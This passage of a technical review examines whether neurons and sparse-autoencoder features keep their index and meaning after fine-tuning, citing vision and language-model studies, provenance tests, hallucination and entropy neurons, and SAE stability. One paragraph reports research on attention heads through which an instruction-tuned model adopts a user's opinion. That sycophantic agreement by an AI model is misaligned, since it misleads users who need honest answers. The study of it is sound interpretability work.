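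Szabó and colleagues also found that some neurons adapted to detect related features. ImageNet contains many animal faces, and some neurons that detected parts of them changed slightly to detect parts of human faces. Visualisations of neurons in this network contain a repeating pattern, spaced anywhere from 4 to about 120 pixels apart. A neuron's spacing usually stayed the same after fine-tuning, even when the content of its pattern changed.

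For AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 neurons that changed concept between ImageNet and Places by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| Similarity between old and new concept | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

White dogs and waterfalls, for instance, are both white. The categories are loose, and the study doesn't report how often two randomly chosen concepts would seem similar in one of these ways. Still, the table fits the idea that fine-tuning adjusts a neuron's existing weights instead of building a detector from scratch.

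This continuity is also indirect evidence that neurons keep their positions, as expected when the fine-tuned network starts as a copy of the original. If neurons had traded places, the roles at a given index before and after fine-tuning would usually be unrelated. But none of the three studies searched the rest of the layer for a better match, so they can't rule out that a few neurons did.

Searching for each original neuron's closest match may be less informative when the fine-tuning dataset is small. After fine-tuning on flowers or on cat and dog breeds, Szabó and colleagues could not tell apart the visualisations of many neurons in the higher layers. If, say, neurons 52 and 310 become near-duplicates, the original neuron 52 may match both about equally well.

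Neurons can also change quickly. In a separate run on the celebrity photographs, facial features appeared in the visualisations after only 100 to 600 training images. A neuron's meaning may therefore change even during a short fine-tuning run, especially at a high learning rate.

### The same neuron can end up with different roles

Gonthier and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved. For each layer, they took the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two networks' weights, and then averaged over layers:

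| Networks compared | Average distance |
|---|---|
| ImageNet network and copy fine-tuned on about 6,000 paintings (IconArt) | 0.14 |
| ImageNet network and copy fine-tuned on RASTA | 1.26 |
| Two copies fine-tuned on RASTA with the same settings | 1.23 |
| Network trained on RASTA from scratch and its own random start | 8.13 |

The copy fine-tuned on RASTA moved less than a sixth as far from its starting weights as the network trained from scratch did. Part of this difference could come from the training settings, since the network trained from scratch had up to 200 passes through the data and the fine-tuned copy had at most 20. The averages can't show whether any particular neuron stayed within half the distance to its nearest neighbour.

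The third row shows that two copies with the same settings ended up about as far from each other as the first copy was from the ImageNet network. If both had moved 1.26 in unrelated directions, the distance between them would be √(1.26² + 1.26²), or 1.78. The smaller distance of 1.23 implies that their movements had a cosine similarity of about

1 − 1.23² / (2 × 1.26²) = 0.52

so the two copies moved partly in the same direction. This is a rough estimate because the published distances are averages over layers.

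The differences were large enough to change what one neuron responded to. Gonthier and colleagues followed neuron 52 of a middle layer through ten fine-tuning runs, two for each of five groups of settings. In one run, its top images were all of buildings. In another with the same settings, they also included colourful flowers. These two runs differed only in the order of the training images and the random starting weights of the new output layer. In a run with other settings, the neuron responded only to black-and-white images.

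An explanation of neuron 52 in one fine-tuned copy may therefore be wrong for another, even though both copies inherited the neuron from the same original network. The example doesn't show how common such differences are, because Gonthier and colleagues didn't report the overlap between runs for all neurons.

Some new roles depend less on the original neuron. Gonthier and colleagues kept only the early layers of an ImageNet-trained network, froze them, and trained the rest from random weights on paintings. A drapery detector still appeared in the middle of the network. The paintings and the early layers were enough to produce such a detector, but which neuron became the detector would depend on the random initial weights.

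Together, the three studies suggest that neurons keep their position while their meanings drift, and that those meanings drift more in later layers. The evidence about depth comes only from InceptionV1, because Zhou and colleagues compared neurons before and after fine-tuning only in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

### Does the same pattern hold in vision transformers?

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, measured how widely a CLIP transformer spreads its attention over the patches of an image. The transformer has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Even at the highest learning rate tested, the spread stayed within 1.8% of its original value in the first four blocks. In the last block, it fell by 18.5% after fine-tuning on photographs of pets. This matches the pattern in convolutional networks, but attention can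 change without any neuron changing its role, and vice versa.

Xia's results also suggest that where the weights change can matter more than how much. On satellite images, fine-tuning only the last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than fine-tuning the whole network at a lower one. Yet the network with only its last block fine-tuned kept 83.8% of its original accuracy on an unrelated set of images, while the fully fine-tuned network kept 22.3%. This may be because changes in early blocks alter the inputs of every later block.

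*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a neuron-level comparison. It labelled 768 units in each block of three transformers before and after fine-tuning on two new tasks, identifying 200 species of bird and identifying eight types of blood cell. The labelling method, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP to find which of 20,000 common English words best fits the images that most activate a unit.

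Fine-tuning generally reduced the number of different concepts in the late layers. After fine-tuning on blood cell images, labels for colours and textures became more common, while labels for objects and living things became rarer. *Concept-Monitor* found a similar shift in a ResNet-34 fine-tuned on retina scans, where fewer neurons detected objects and scenes and more responded to dots and patterns.

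How much a transformer changed also depended on its earlier training. When fine-tuned on birds, DINOv2 hardly changed and reached 87% accuracy, while CLIP reached 80% and its late layers shifted strongly towards natural things. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 already had suitable features. If so, how likely a neuron is to keep its meaning depends on both its depth and how useful that meaning is for the new task.

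We can't tell from these counts how many neurons kept their labels, because switches in opposite directions would cancel out. Dorszewski and colleagues have published their labels and fine-tuned models, so others could make the same-index comparison. But the labelled units are the outputs of each block's feed-forward layer, which have no nonlinearity of their own and so are not neurons in the sense used here.

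Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, found a much larger change at the output of a CLIP transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, where CKA similarity to the original was only 0.40. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features, trained on the original network's activations. Only 19% of the features active in the original network were still active after fine-tuning. This figure may exaggerate the loss, because the autoencoder could no longer reconstruct the activations accurately and may have missed features that had only changed direction.

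Much of this drift was unnecessary for the new task. When Morelli and colleagues added a penalty on changes to the network's output activations, CKA similarity stayed at about 1.00 and 67% of features survived. ImageNet accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 81.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers who want to keep a fine-tuned network comparable with its base model could try a similar penalty on the neurons they care about.

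A neuron's old meaning may also survive elsewhere in its layer. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on one set of image classes and then on others. They fitted a linear map from the network's new activations for the first set of images back to its old ones, then used a sparse autoencoder to look for the old features. Many features that had seemed lost reappeared, though fewer tended to as the network learned more tasks. The layer had kept much of the information, but not always in its original form. Similarly, a neuron that detected dogs before fine-tuning may stop doing so even though a combination of neurons in its layer still can.

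## How far do neurons in language models keep their meaning through fine-tuning?

Neurons in language models keep their order even through very long fine-tuning, and many seem to keep much of their meaning. The evidence about order is strong and comes from more than twenty public models, but the evidence about meaning is patchier. The most direct measurement, which correlates each neuron's activations before and after fine-tuning, comes from a small 2021 model. Studies of larger models use less direct signs, such as a neuron's weights or its place in a ranking.

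### Testing whether neurons stay in order

Zhu and colleagues designed their test to find out whether two models share an origin, for example when a developer suspects that someone has fine-tuned a copy of its weights. For one layer, it has four steps:

1. Compare every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, using the cosine similarity of their incoming weights.
2. Find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity.
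3. Measure how closely the partners follow the original order.
4. Calculate how often two unrelated models would do as well by chance.

The measure of order is Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6·Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of neurons in the layer and π(i) is the partner of neuron i. If the partners of five neurons are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and r is 0.9. If the partners are 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3, they add up to 26 and r is −0.3.

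For two unrelated models, every assignment is equally likely, because training treats neurons alike whatever their starting order. So r varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√h, or 0.011 for 8,192 neurons. Zhu and colleagues convert r into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would produce a value at least as high, and combine the p-values from all the layers. The calculation is valid whatever text the models learned from, so shared training data shouldn't make unrelated models appear related.

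The test covered all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design as Llama 7B. Of these pairs, 69 share an origin, and each of them had a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can handle. The p-values for the other 141 pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for unrelated models. Matching neurons by their activations instead of their weights gave the same result.

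One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model that developers made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Its neurons were still in the same order as Llama 2's.

Neuron order also correctly indicated whether models were related when their outputs were misleading. CodeLlama, a programming model fine-tuned from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-token predictions than two separately trained models did, but its neurons kept Llama 2's order.

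Zhu and colleagues also trained two models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. At four checkpoints, the last after 18 billion tokens, the p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, so the test found no more alignment between neurons than expected by chance. Training on the same data doesn't put neurons in the same order, at least this early in training, whereas models that start from the same weights keep their neurons in order for hundreds of billions of tokens.

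The test is so sensitive that it can produce these tiny p-values even if most neurons no longer match their originals. Suppose that a random 7% of the neurons in each layer match their own originals and the rest match random partners. Then r is about 0.07, which over 32 layers of about 11,000 neurons each pushes the combined p-value below the smallest number the computer can represent. Kwok and colleagues' search is more informative about the share of neurons that stay in place. For fine-tuned BERT models, it found no better match than the original order.

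### Finding neurons that someone has moved

Someone could hide a model's origin from the test by shuffling its neurons after fine-tuning, which would not change the model's behavior. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version of the test that works on shuffled models.

This version relies on the design of Llama's neurons, each of which has two sets of incoming weights. For an input x, the activation is

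σ(g·x) × (u·x)

where g holds the gate weights, u holds the up-projection weights, and σ is a nonlinear function. Anyone who shuffles the neurons has to move both sets of weights together, or the output will change. The second version matches the neurons twice, once by the values of g·x and once by the values of u·x, and checks whether the two assignments agree. If someone has moved neuron 52 to position 310, both assignments should pair 52 with 310. In unrelated models, they have no reason to agree.

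This version detected all the related pairs among the 21 models. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its values for unrelated pairs were close to evenly spread.

It can also compare single layers from models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means deleting parts of the larger model and training what remains. The larger model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, and the smaller has 28 layers of 8,192. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and identified which layers Meta had kept. In the first layer, the surviving neurons came from all over the original layer, not just its first 8,192 positions. Neuron 52 of the pruned model is therefore probably not neuron 52 of the original, even though the two models share weights. Matching neurons by index would fail here, but researchers can use the assignment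 to match them correctly.

In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues removed the inherited neurons from Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, by replacing one feed-forward layer at a time with a new layer twice as wide. They trained each new layer, starting from random weights, to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs. The test still linked all 32 replacement layers to Llama 2, with values of 10⁻²⁶ or lower. Learning to imitate a layer closely therefore seems to recreate at least some of its neurons. This is consistent with Yamins and Nayebi's theorem that, under strong assumptions, layers that share information must have matching neurons. Training two language models on the same text does much less to make their neurons match, because the text doesn't specify what any one layer should output.

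### Why preserved order isn't preserved meaning

A neuron can match its original while responding to almost entirely different inputs. Each neuron in Llama 7B has a list of 4,096 incoming weights. Two unrelated lists of this length typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero, and the highest of 11,000 such similarities is about 0.06. A fine-tuned neuron with a similarity of 0.1 to its original would therefore still match it. But if the inputs varied equally in all directions, the correlation between the old and new values of u·x, the dot product of the neuron's incoming weights and its input, would be only 0.1.

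Most neurons have probably changed far less than this, but the test can't confirm it.

### Correlating a neuron with its earlier self

In *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units* (2021), Meftah, Semmar and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed each neuron's activations. They studied a 200-unit layer of a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. They trained the network on news articles to label words, for example as nouns or verbs, and then fine-tuned it on tweets. They ran the same tweets through the network before and after fine-tuning and correlated every unit's old activations with every unit's new ones.

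Most units correlated strongly with their fine-tuned versions, which appears as a bright diagonal in the published charts. The charts also include correlations between different units, which show that units generally had not swapped roles. However, the paper does not report an average correlation, and a network this small may not behave like a modern language model.

Meftah and colleagues regarded this stability as a problem, because some units kept responding to words in ways that suited news articles but not tweets. Before fine-tuning, unit 169 responded most to proper nouns such as "George" and "Washington". During fine-tuning, its top words also included "Man" and "Father", which people often capitalise in tweets. The fine-tuned model often mislabelled capitalised words such as "Award" and "Night" as proper nouns, although a model trained only on tweets labelled these examples correctly.

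Unit 169 may not have changed as much as its top words suggest. In news articles, a capital letter in the middle of a sentence nearly always marks a proper noun, so a detector of capital letters and a detector of proper nouns would respond to the same words. The unit may have detected capital letters all along, and tweets made this visible. To tell a change in the neuron from a change in the text, researchers need to compare the old and new activations on the same words.

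### Reading a neuron's weights as a word

Another method takes much less compute and needs no text. In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) took the up-projection weights of each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, multiplied them by the unembedding matrix as if they were a state of the residual stream, and recorded the token with the highest logit. For neuron 1,442 in layer 26, that token was "dog", and other high-scoring tokens included "puppy" and words for "dog" in other languages.

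Davies then did the same for the instruct version of the model, which Meta had fine-tuned to answer questions and follow instructions. The top token was the same in both versions for 75.4% of neurons. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so random choices would almost never agree. Chance agreement would be higher if some tokens come top for many neurons, but probably still far below 75%.

The dog neuron was among those that kept their top token, and it had a similar effect in both models. When Davies set its activation to a high value, the base model gave "dog" a probability of over 0.9 as the next word after "My favourite animal is", and the instruct model talked about dogs every time it was asked for its favourite animal.

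A shared top token is weaker evidence for other neurons, because it comes from only one of the three sets of weights that determine what a neuron does. It does not reflect the gate weights, which help determine when the neuron is active, or the outgoing weights, which determine its effect. For a "California" neuron in the last layer, the top token correctly identified the subject but not the direction of the effect, since Davies had to force the activation to a strongly negative value to make the model predict "California".

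About 113,000 neurons (24.6%) have a new top token, but some of them may still have the same meaning, and some of the other 75.4% may have changed in meaning. The same caution applies to the concept labels that Zhou and colleagues gave to neurons in image networks.

### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity predicts hallucination, a plausible but false answer from the model. They tested whether a small group of such neurons carried the same information before and after instruction tuning.

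They asked an instruct model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was writing the answer, then trained a classifier to predict from these contributions whether the answer was false. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the contributions, and training penalised the total size of the weights, which drove most of them to zero. The neurons with positive weights, which they called H-Neurons, made up less than 0.1% of all neurons in each of the six models they tested.

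Gao and colleagues then applied each classifier, without retraining it, to the instruct model's base model. A classifier identifies neurons only by their index, so this works only if enough neurons at those positions already carried similar information. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. All six classifiers scored above 0.5 on three sets of questions, and those for the two Mistral models scored above 0.86 on trivia.

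This is good evidence that the neurons as a group kept some of their meaning, but weaker evidence about any one of them, since the classifier adds up contributions from several neurons and could still work if a few had changed. A classifier trained on random neurons would be a stricter baseline than guessing. On the instruct version of one Mistral model, such a classifier classified 61.7% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 78.4% for the H-Neurons and 50% for guessing. Some of the success on base models may therefore come from information that many neurons carry.

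Gao and colleagues also measured how much instruction tuning changed the direction of each neuron's weights. They ranked all the neurons in a model from 0 for the largest change to 1 for the smallest, so a random group would average 0.5. The H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small, so they were among the least changed. In the Gemma and Llama models, the averages were above 0.58, which is statistically significant but could be only slightly above the random average.

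Part of this stability may be due to the size of the neurons' weights. If fine-tuning moves two weight vectors by the same distance, the longer one changes direction less. Gao and colleagues selected neurons by their contribution to the layer's output, which may favour neurons with large outgoing weights. Comparing H-Neurons with other neurons whose weights are similarly large would test this.

The meaning of these neurons is less clear than their name suggests. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained similar classifiers in six subject areas, including law, finance and science, using five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 when a classifier was tested in its own area but only 0.563 in a different area. A neuron can therefore remain linked to false answers to trivia questions through fine-tuning without being a general detector of hallucination in either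 model.

### Do the most important neurons change?

The strongest evidence that neurons lose their roles comes from lists of the neurons most involved in a task. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) made such lists for base and instruct versions of two small models, on tasks including naming capital cities and making verbs agree with their subjects. For each task, they ranked neurons by the difference in average activation between eight prompts that had the relevant property and eight that did not. They then compared the top 200 neurons in each base model with the top 200 in its instruct version.

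Between 12% and 29% of the neurons were on both lists. Herring and colleagues conclude that "fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons," although the overlap is far above chance. Two random lists of 200 from N neurons would share 200 × 200/N of them on average. That is 0.3 neurons for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 131,072 (16 layers of 8,192), and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-3B, which has about 396,000.

These figures are slightly too low, because both lists come mostly from the last few layers. For capital cities in Llama, 178 of the base model's neurons and 173 of the instruct model's were in the last three layers, which contain 24,576 neurons. Random choices with this pattern would share about 178 × 173/24,576, or 1.3. The same correction gives the last column here:

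| Model | Task | Shared neurons out of 200 | Chance, all layers | Chance, allowing for late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Capital cities | 29 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject–verb agreement | 39 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Capital cities | 58 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Subject–verb agreement | 24 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In every row, the number of shared neurons is at least 20 times the corrected chance level. Some of this overlap could come from neurons that activate strongly on many kinds of text and so reach the top of many lists. Herring and colleagues excluded the most extreme of these neurons. Comparing the lists for two different tasks in the same model would show how much the rest contribute to the overlap.

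### Why a list can change more than its neurons

Even so, at least 70% of each list changed. But a neuron can drop off a top-200 list without losing its role, because its score falls slightly or other neurons rise past it. Scores near the cut-off are close together. If the scores of 131,072 neurons follow a bell curve, the 200th-highest score is only about 7% above the 400th.

We can estimate how much change the counts imply. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve in both models, and ρ is the correlation between a neuron's score in the base model and its score in the instruct model. For Llama-3.2-1B, the expected overlap is roughly:

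| Correlation ρ | Shared neurons out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 115 |
| 0.9 | 85 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 30 |

At a correlation of 0.9, more than half the neurons would therefore drop off the list. The 29 and 39 neurons that Llama's lists share correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.75. At 0.7, a typical neuron on the base model's list would still rank in about the top 2% in the instruct model. These estimates are rough, because real scores have more extreme values than a bell curve and allowing for the late layers would lower the correlations somewhat. The counts suggest that fine-tuning changed the neurons noticeably but did not replace them.

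Checking where the neurons that dropped off the list rank in the instruct model would settle the matter. If most are between 201st and 2,000th, they probably still contribute to the task. If they are scattered through the whole ranking, fine-tuning did shift their function to other neurons. Using more prompts would also help, because with only eight in each set, a change in a neuron's response to one prompt can noticeably alter its average.

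Lists of selected neurons can also change when the model stays the same. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) adapted the H-Neuron method to Gemma 3 4B and repeated the selection five times on random resamples of the same training data. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average similarity was between 0.45 and 0.69 for each of three sets of questions. At a similarity of 0.47, two lists of ten neurons share about six.

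This happens because many neurons carry nearly the same signal. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron that the method had left out. If neurons 52 and 310 are almost identical, for example, the method can use either one or split the weight between them. The penalty depends on the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, so it is the same whether neuron 52 gets a weight of 1 or each neuron gets 0.5. Since the choice makes little difference to the fit or the penalty, a few different training examples can change which neuron the method picks.

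Cavus and colleagues also compared Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. Gemma's list for trivia and MedGemma's list for biomedical questions shared three neurons, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.23. Gemma's own lists for trivia and biomedical questions were only slightly more similar, at 0.29, so most of the difference between the two models' lists could come from the change of questions.

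### A list that hardly changes

Entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence, are much more stable. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified the top ten in the last feed-forward layer of several base models and their fine-tuned versions:

| Base model and fine-tuned version | Shared neurons out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and instruct version | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and version trained on example answers | 10 |
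| Mistral 7B and instruct version | 9 |
| Mistral 7B and version trained on example answers | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B and instruct version | 9 |

Two random lists of ten neurons from a layer of 14,336 would share 0.007 neurons on average. The shared neurons' values on the measure used to identify them had also generally changed by less than 1% of the measure's average value.

This list probably changes less because few other neurons combine such large outgoing weights with so little direct effect on the logits. The ranking also comes from the weights, so it doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. But outgoing weights don't show whether the neurons still activate on the same text.

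*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides some evidence that entropy neurons keep their role through fine-tuning but become less important. The paper measured how much prediction error changed when the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium were replaced with their averages. In ordinary fine-tuned copies of these models, replacing the neurons still had a notable effect, though a smaller one than in the originals.

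Fine-tuning can also strengthen a component's existing role. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads at the same index in Llama 3.1 8B and its instruct version, looking for those involved in adopting a user's opinion. The ten strongest heads in the early layers of the instruct model had an average effect of 0.116, while the same heads in the base model averaged 0.051. Choosing heads because they are strong in one model exaggerates the difference, since some will have been strong partly by chance. A line fitted through the early heads had a slope of 1.33, which suggests a more modest increase. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened heads that were already involved in adopting the user's opinion, although the two models' top tens only partly overlapped.

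### The answer depends on the text

Fine-tuning may change a neuron's behaviour on one kind of text but not another. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared whole layers of Gemma-2-9B and its instruct version. Layers at the same depth had similar activations on ordinary web text, but the later layers differed on prompts that gave instructions. Later layers also change more in image networks, but in Gemma the difference appeared only on the kind of text that instruction tuning targets.

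A comparison on web text alone could therefore make neurons look more stable than they are in conversation. Comparisons that use only conversations have the opposite problem. A base model has seldom seen text in that format, so its neurons may respond differently even if they represent the same features.

Measures of whole layers can also miss changes that matter. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that activation vectors kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 throughout fine-tuning, although the features that sparse autoencoders extracted from them changed substantially. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) found that neurons specific to particular instructions had much the same distribution across layers before and after fine-tuning, but the distribution could stay the same even if different neurons became instruction-specific.

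The measurement that Meftah and colleagues made on 200 units would avoid most of these problems, and it is practical for large models. Because fine-tuning preserves neuron order, comparing Llama 3.1 8B with its instruct version requires only one correlation per neuron, or 458,752 in all. Searching for every neuron's best match would require about 210 billion. Researchers could calculate the same-index correlations separately for web text and conversations, then search for better matches only for neurons with low correlations.

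## Do features found by sparse autoencoders correspond better than single neurons?

Features found by sparse autoencoders often have recognisable counterparts in separately trained language models, and they may match better than neurons do. It is hard to say how much better, because two autoencoders trained on the same model also find partly different features. Most features seem to survive fine-tuning, though many become active on different text.

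### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations. For the list of activations h at one layer, it computes

z = relu(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each number in z is the activation of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping the number of active features small. Older autoencoders keep this number small with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the feature activations. TopK autoencoders instead keep the k highest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more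 active features than others.

In the first section's example, one network's neurons mix the other network's cat neuron a₁ and car neuron a₂, with b₁ = a₁ + a₂ and b₂ = a₁ + 2a₂. If a₁ and a₂ are unrelated and vary equally, a₁ has a correlation of only 0.71 with b₁ and 0.45 with b₂. But if cats and cars never appear together, cat pictures give activations along the direction (1, 1) and car pictures along (1, 2). An autoencoder that can use only one feature at a time does best by learning those two directions. Its cat feature then matches a₁ perfectly.

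A dictionary can also have more features than the layer has neurons, so in principle it can separate features that are in superposition. Superposition is the leading explanation for why most neurons don't match. But unless two autoencoders started from the same weights, their features are in unrelated orders, so researchers have to search for matches, as they do with neurons.

### Similar feature spaces in different language models

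Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features have similar relations to one another in different models, even if their directions differ. They compared pairs such as Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, in three steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and pair each feature in one dictionary with its most correlated feature in the other.
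2. Discard pairs that respond mostly to punctuation, spaces or special tokens, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several features share a partner.
3. Compare the decoder directions of the remaining pairs with a score that ignores rotations.

The main score is a version of canonical correlation analysis that first drops the directions with little variation. For the middle layers of the two Gemma-2 models, it was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. Another score, which compares the distances between features, was much lower at 0.195, though still far above its random baseline of 0.0004. Early and late layers matched less well.

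Groups of related features also matched. In the middle layers of the two Pythia models, groups of features about time, the calendar, nature, countries, people and emotions scored between 0.50 and 0.83. Shuffling the pairs within each group lowered the scores to between 0.05 and 0.15. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the countries group did not score significantly higher than shuffled pairs.

These scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, typically about 20% of all pairs. Lan and colleagues don't expect whole dictionaries to match, and they conclude that models share similar subspaces but also have features of their own. Their filters normally removed only pairs with a correlation below 0.1, so the 20% is not comparable with the 1–5% of neurons that passed Gurnee and colleagues' much stricter test. The amount of text was also small. The Gemma models were compared on 22,500 tokens,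 so a feature active on one token in a thousand would fire only about 22 times.

### The same model can yield different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of a single model, Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random starting weights.

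They matched the features one-to-one twice, once by the cosine similarity of encoder weights and once by the cosine similarity of decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and 30% were shared for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more autoencoders were compared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A single autoencoder can therefore miss meaningful features that are present in the model.

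Autoencoder features can fail to match between two models even when the models do not differ. Suppose that two models had identical activations and a researcher trained one autoencoder on each. If the autoencoders shared 42% of their features, the researcher might conclude that the other 58% were peculiar to one model, when none were. To interpret a mismatch, researchers therefore need to train a second autoencoder on each model as a control. If two autoencoders share 42% of their features when trained on the same model and 40% when trained on different models, the missing matches provide almost no evidence that the models differ.

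Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, more with longer training, and less with larger dictionaries. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

### What happens to the features that don't reappear?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across them. They counted a feature as present in another autoencoder if one of that autoencoder's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the others, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

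The 75% looks much better than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoder weights to match.

Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. They did this to make the comparison fairer, because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features also responded more often to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words.

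The unstable features weren't random, however. Those from one autoencoder spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another, which suggests that the autoencoders had divided the same region in different ways. For example, one dictionary might use the three axes of a three-dimensional space, while another uses these directions:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

Each is at right angles to the other two, so together they span the whole space. But the closest match for any axis has a cosine similarity of only 0.67, so all three features would fall below a threshold of 0.7.

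Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they knew the true features. Autoencoders recovered 80 features with no special structure almost perfectly, but failed to recover most of another 20 that all lay in one plane. This shows that the explanation can work, though not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model. The explanation could also reconcile the findings of Paulo and Belrose with those of Lan and colleagues, since two dictionaries can cover similar spaces even when many of their individual features differ.

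More training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but they explained only about 83% to 86% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK version.

### A good reconstruction is not enough

Someone might hope to recognise a reliable dictionary by how accurately it reconstructs the activations. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this doesn't work. They trained autoencoders on small amounts of data and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference with 25 to 50 million tokens, while many features still had no close match:

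| Autoencoder | Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Same partner and both similarities above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The gap between the last two columns shows why having a partner is weak evidence that two features correspond. In one pair with a middling similarity, a feature for medical topics such as cancer was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparative words such as those before "than".

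These autoencoders may also have started from the same weights, which would make their features easier to match than those of independently trained ones. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the features have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 for one pair and 1507 for the other). With thousands of features to choose from, this would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. If the autoencoders did share them, the table probably overstates how many features would recur with a new seed. A shared start would then preserve the order of an autoencoder's features, as it does the order of a network's neurons.

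### One dictionary for several models

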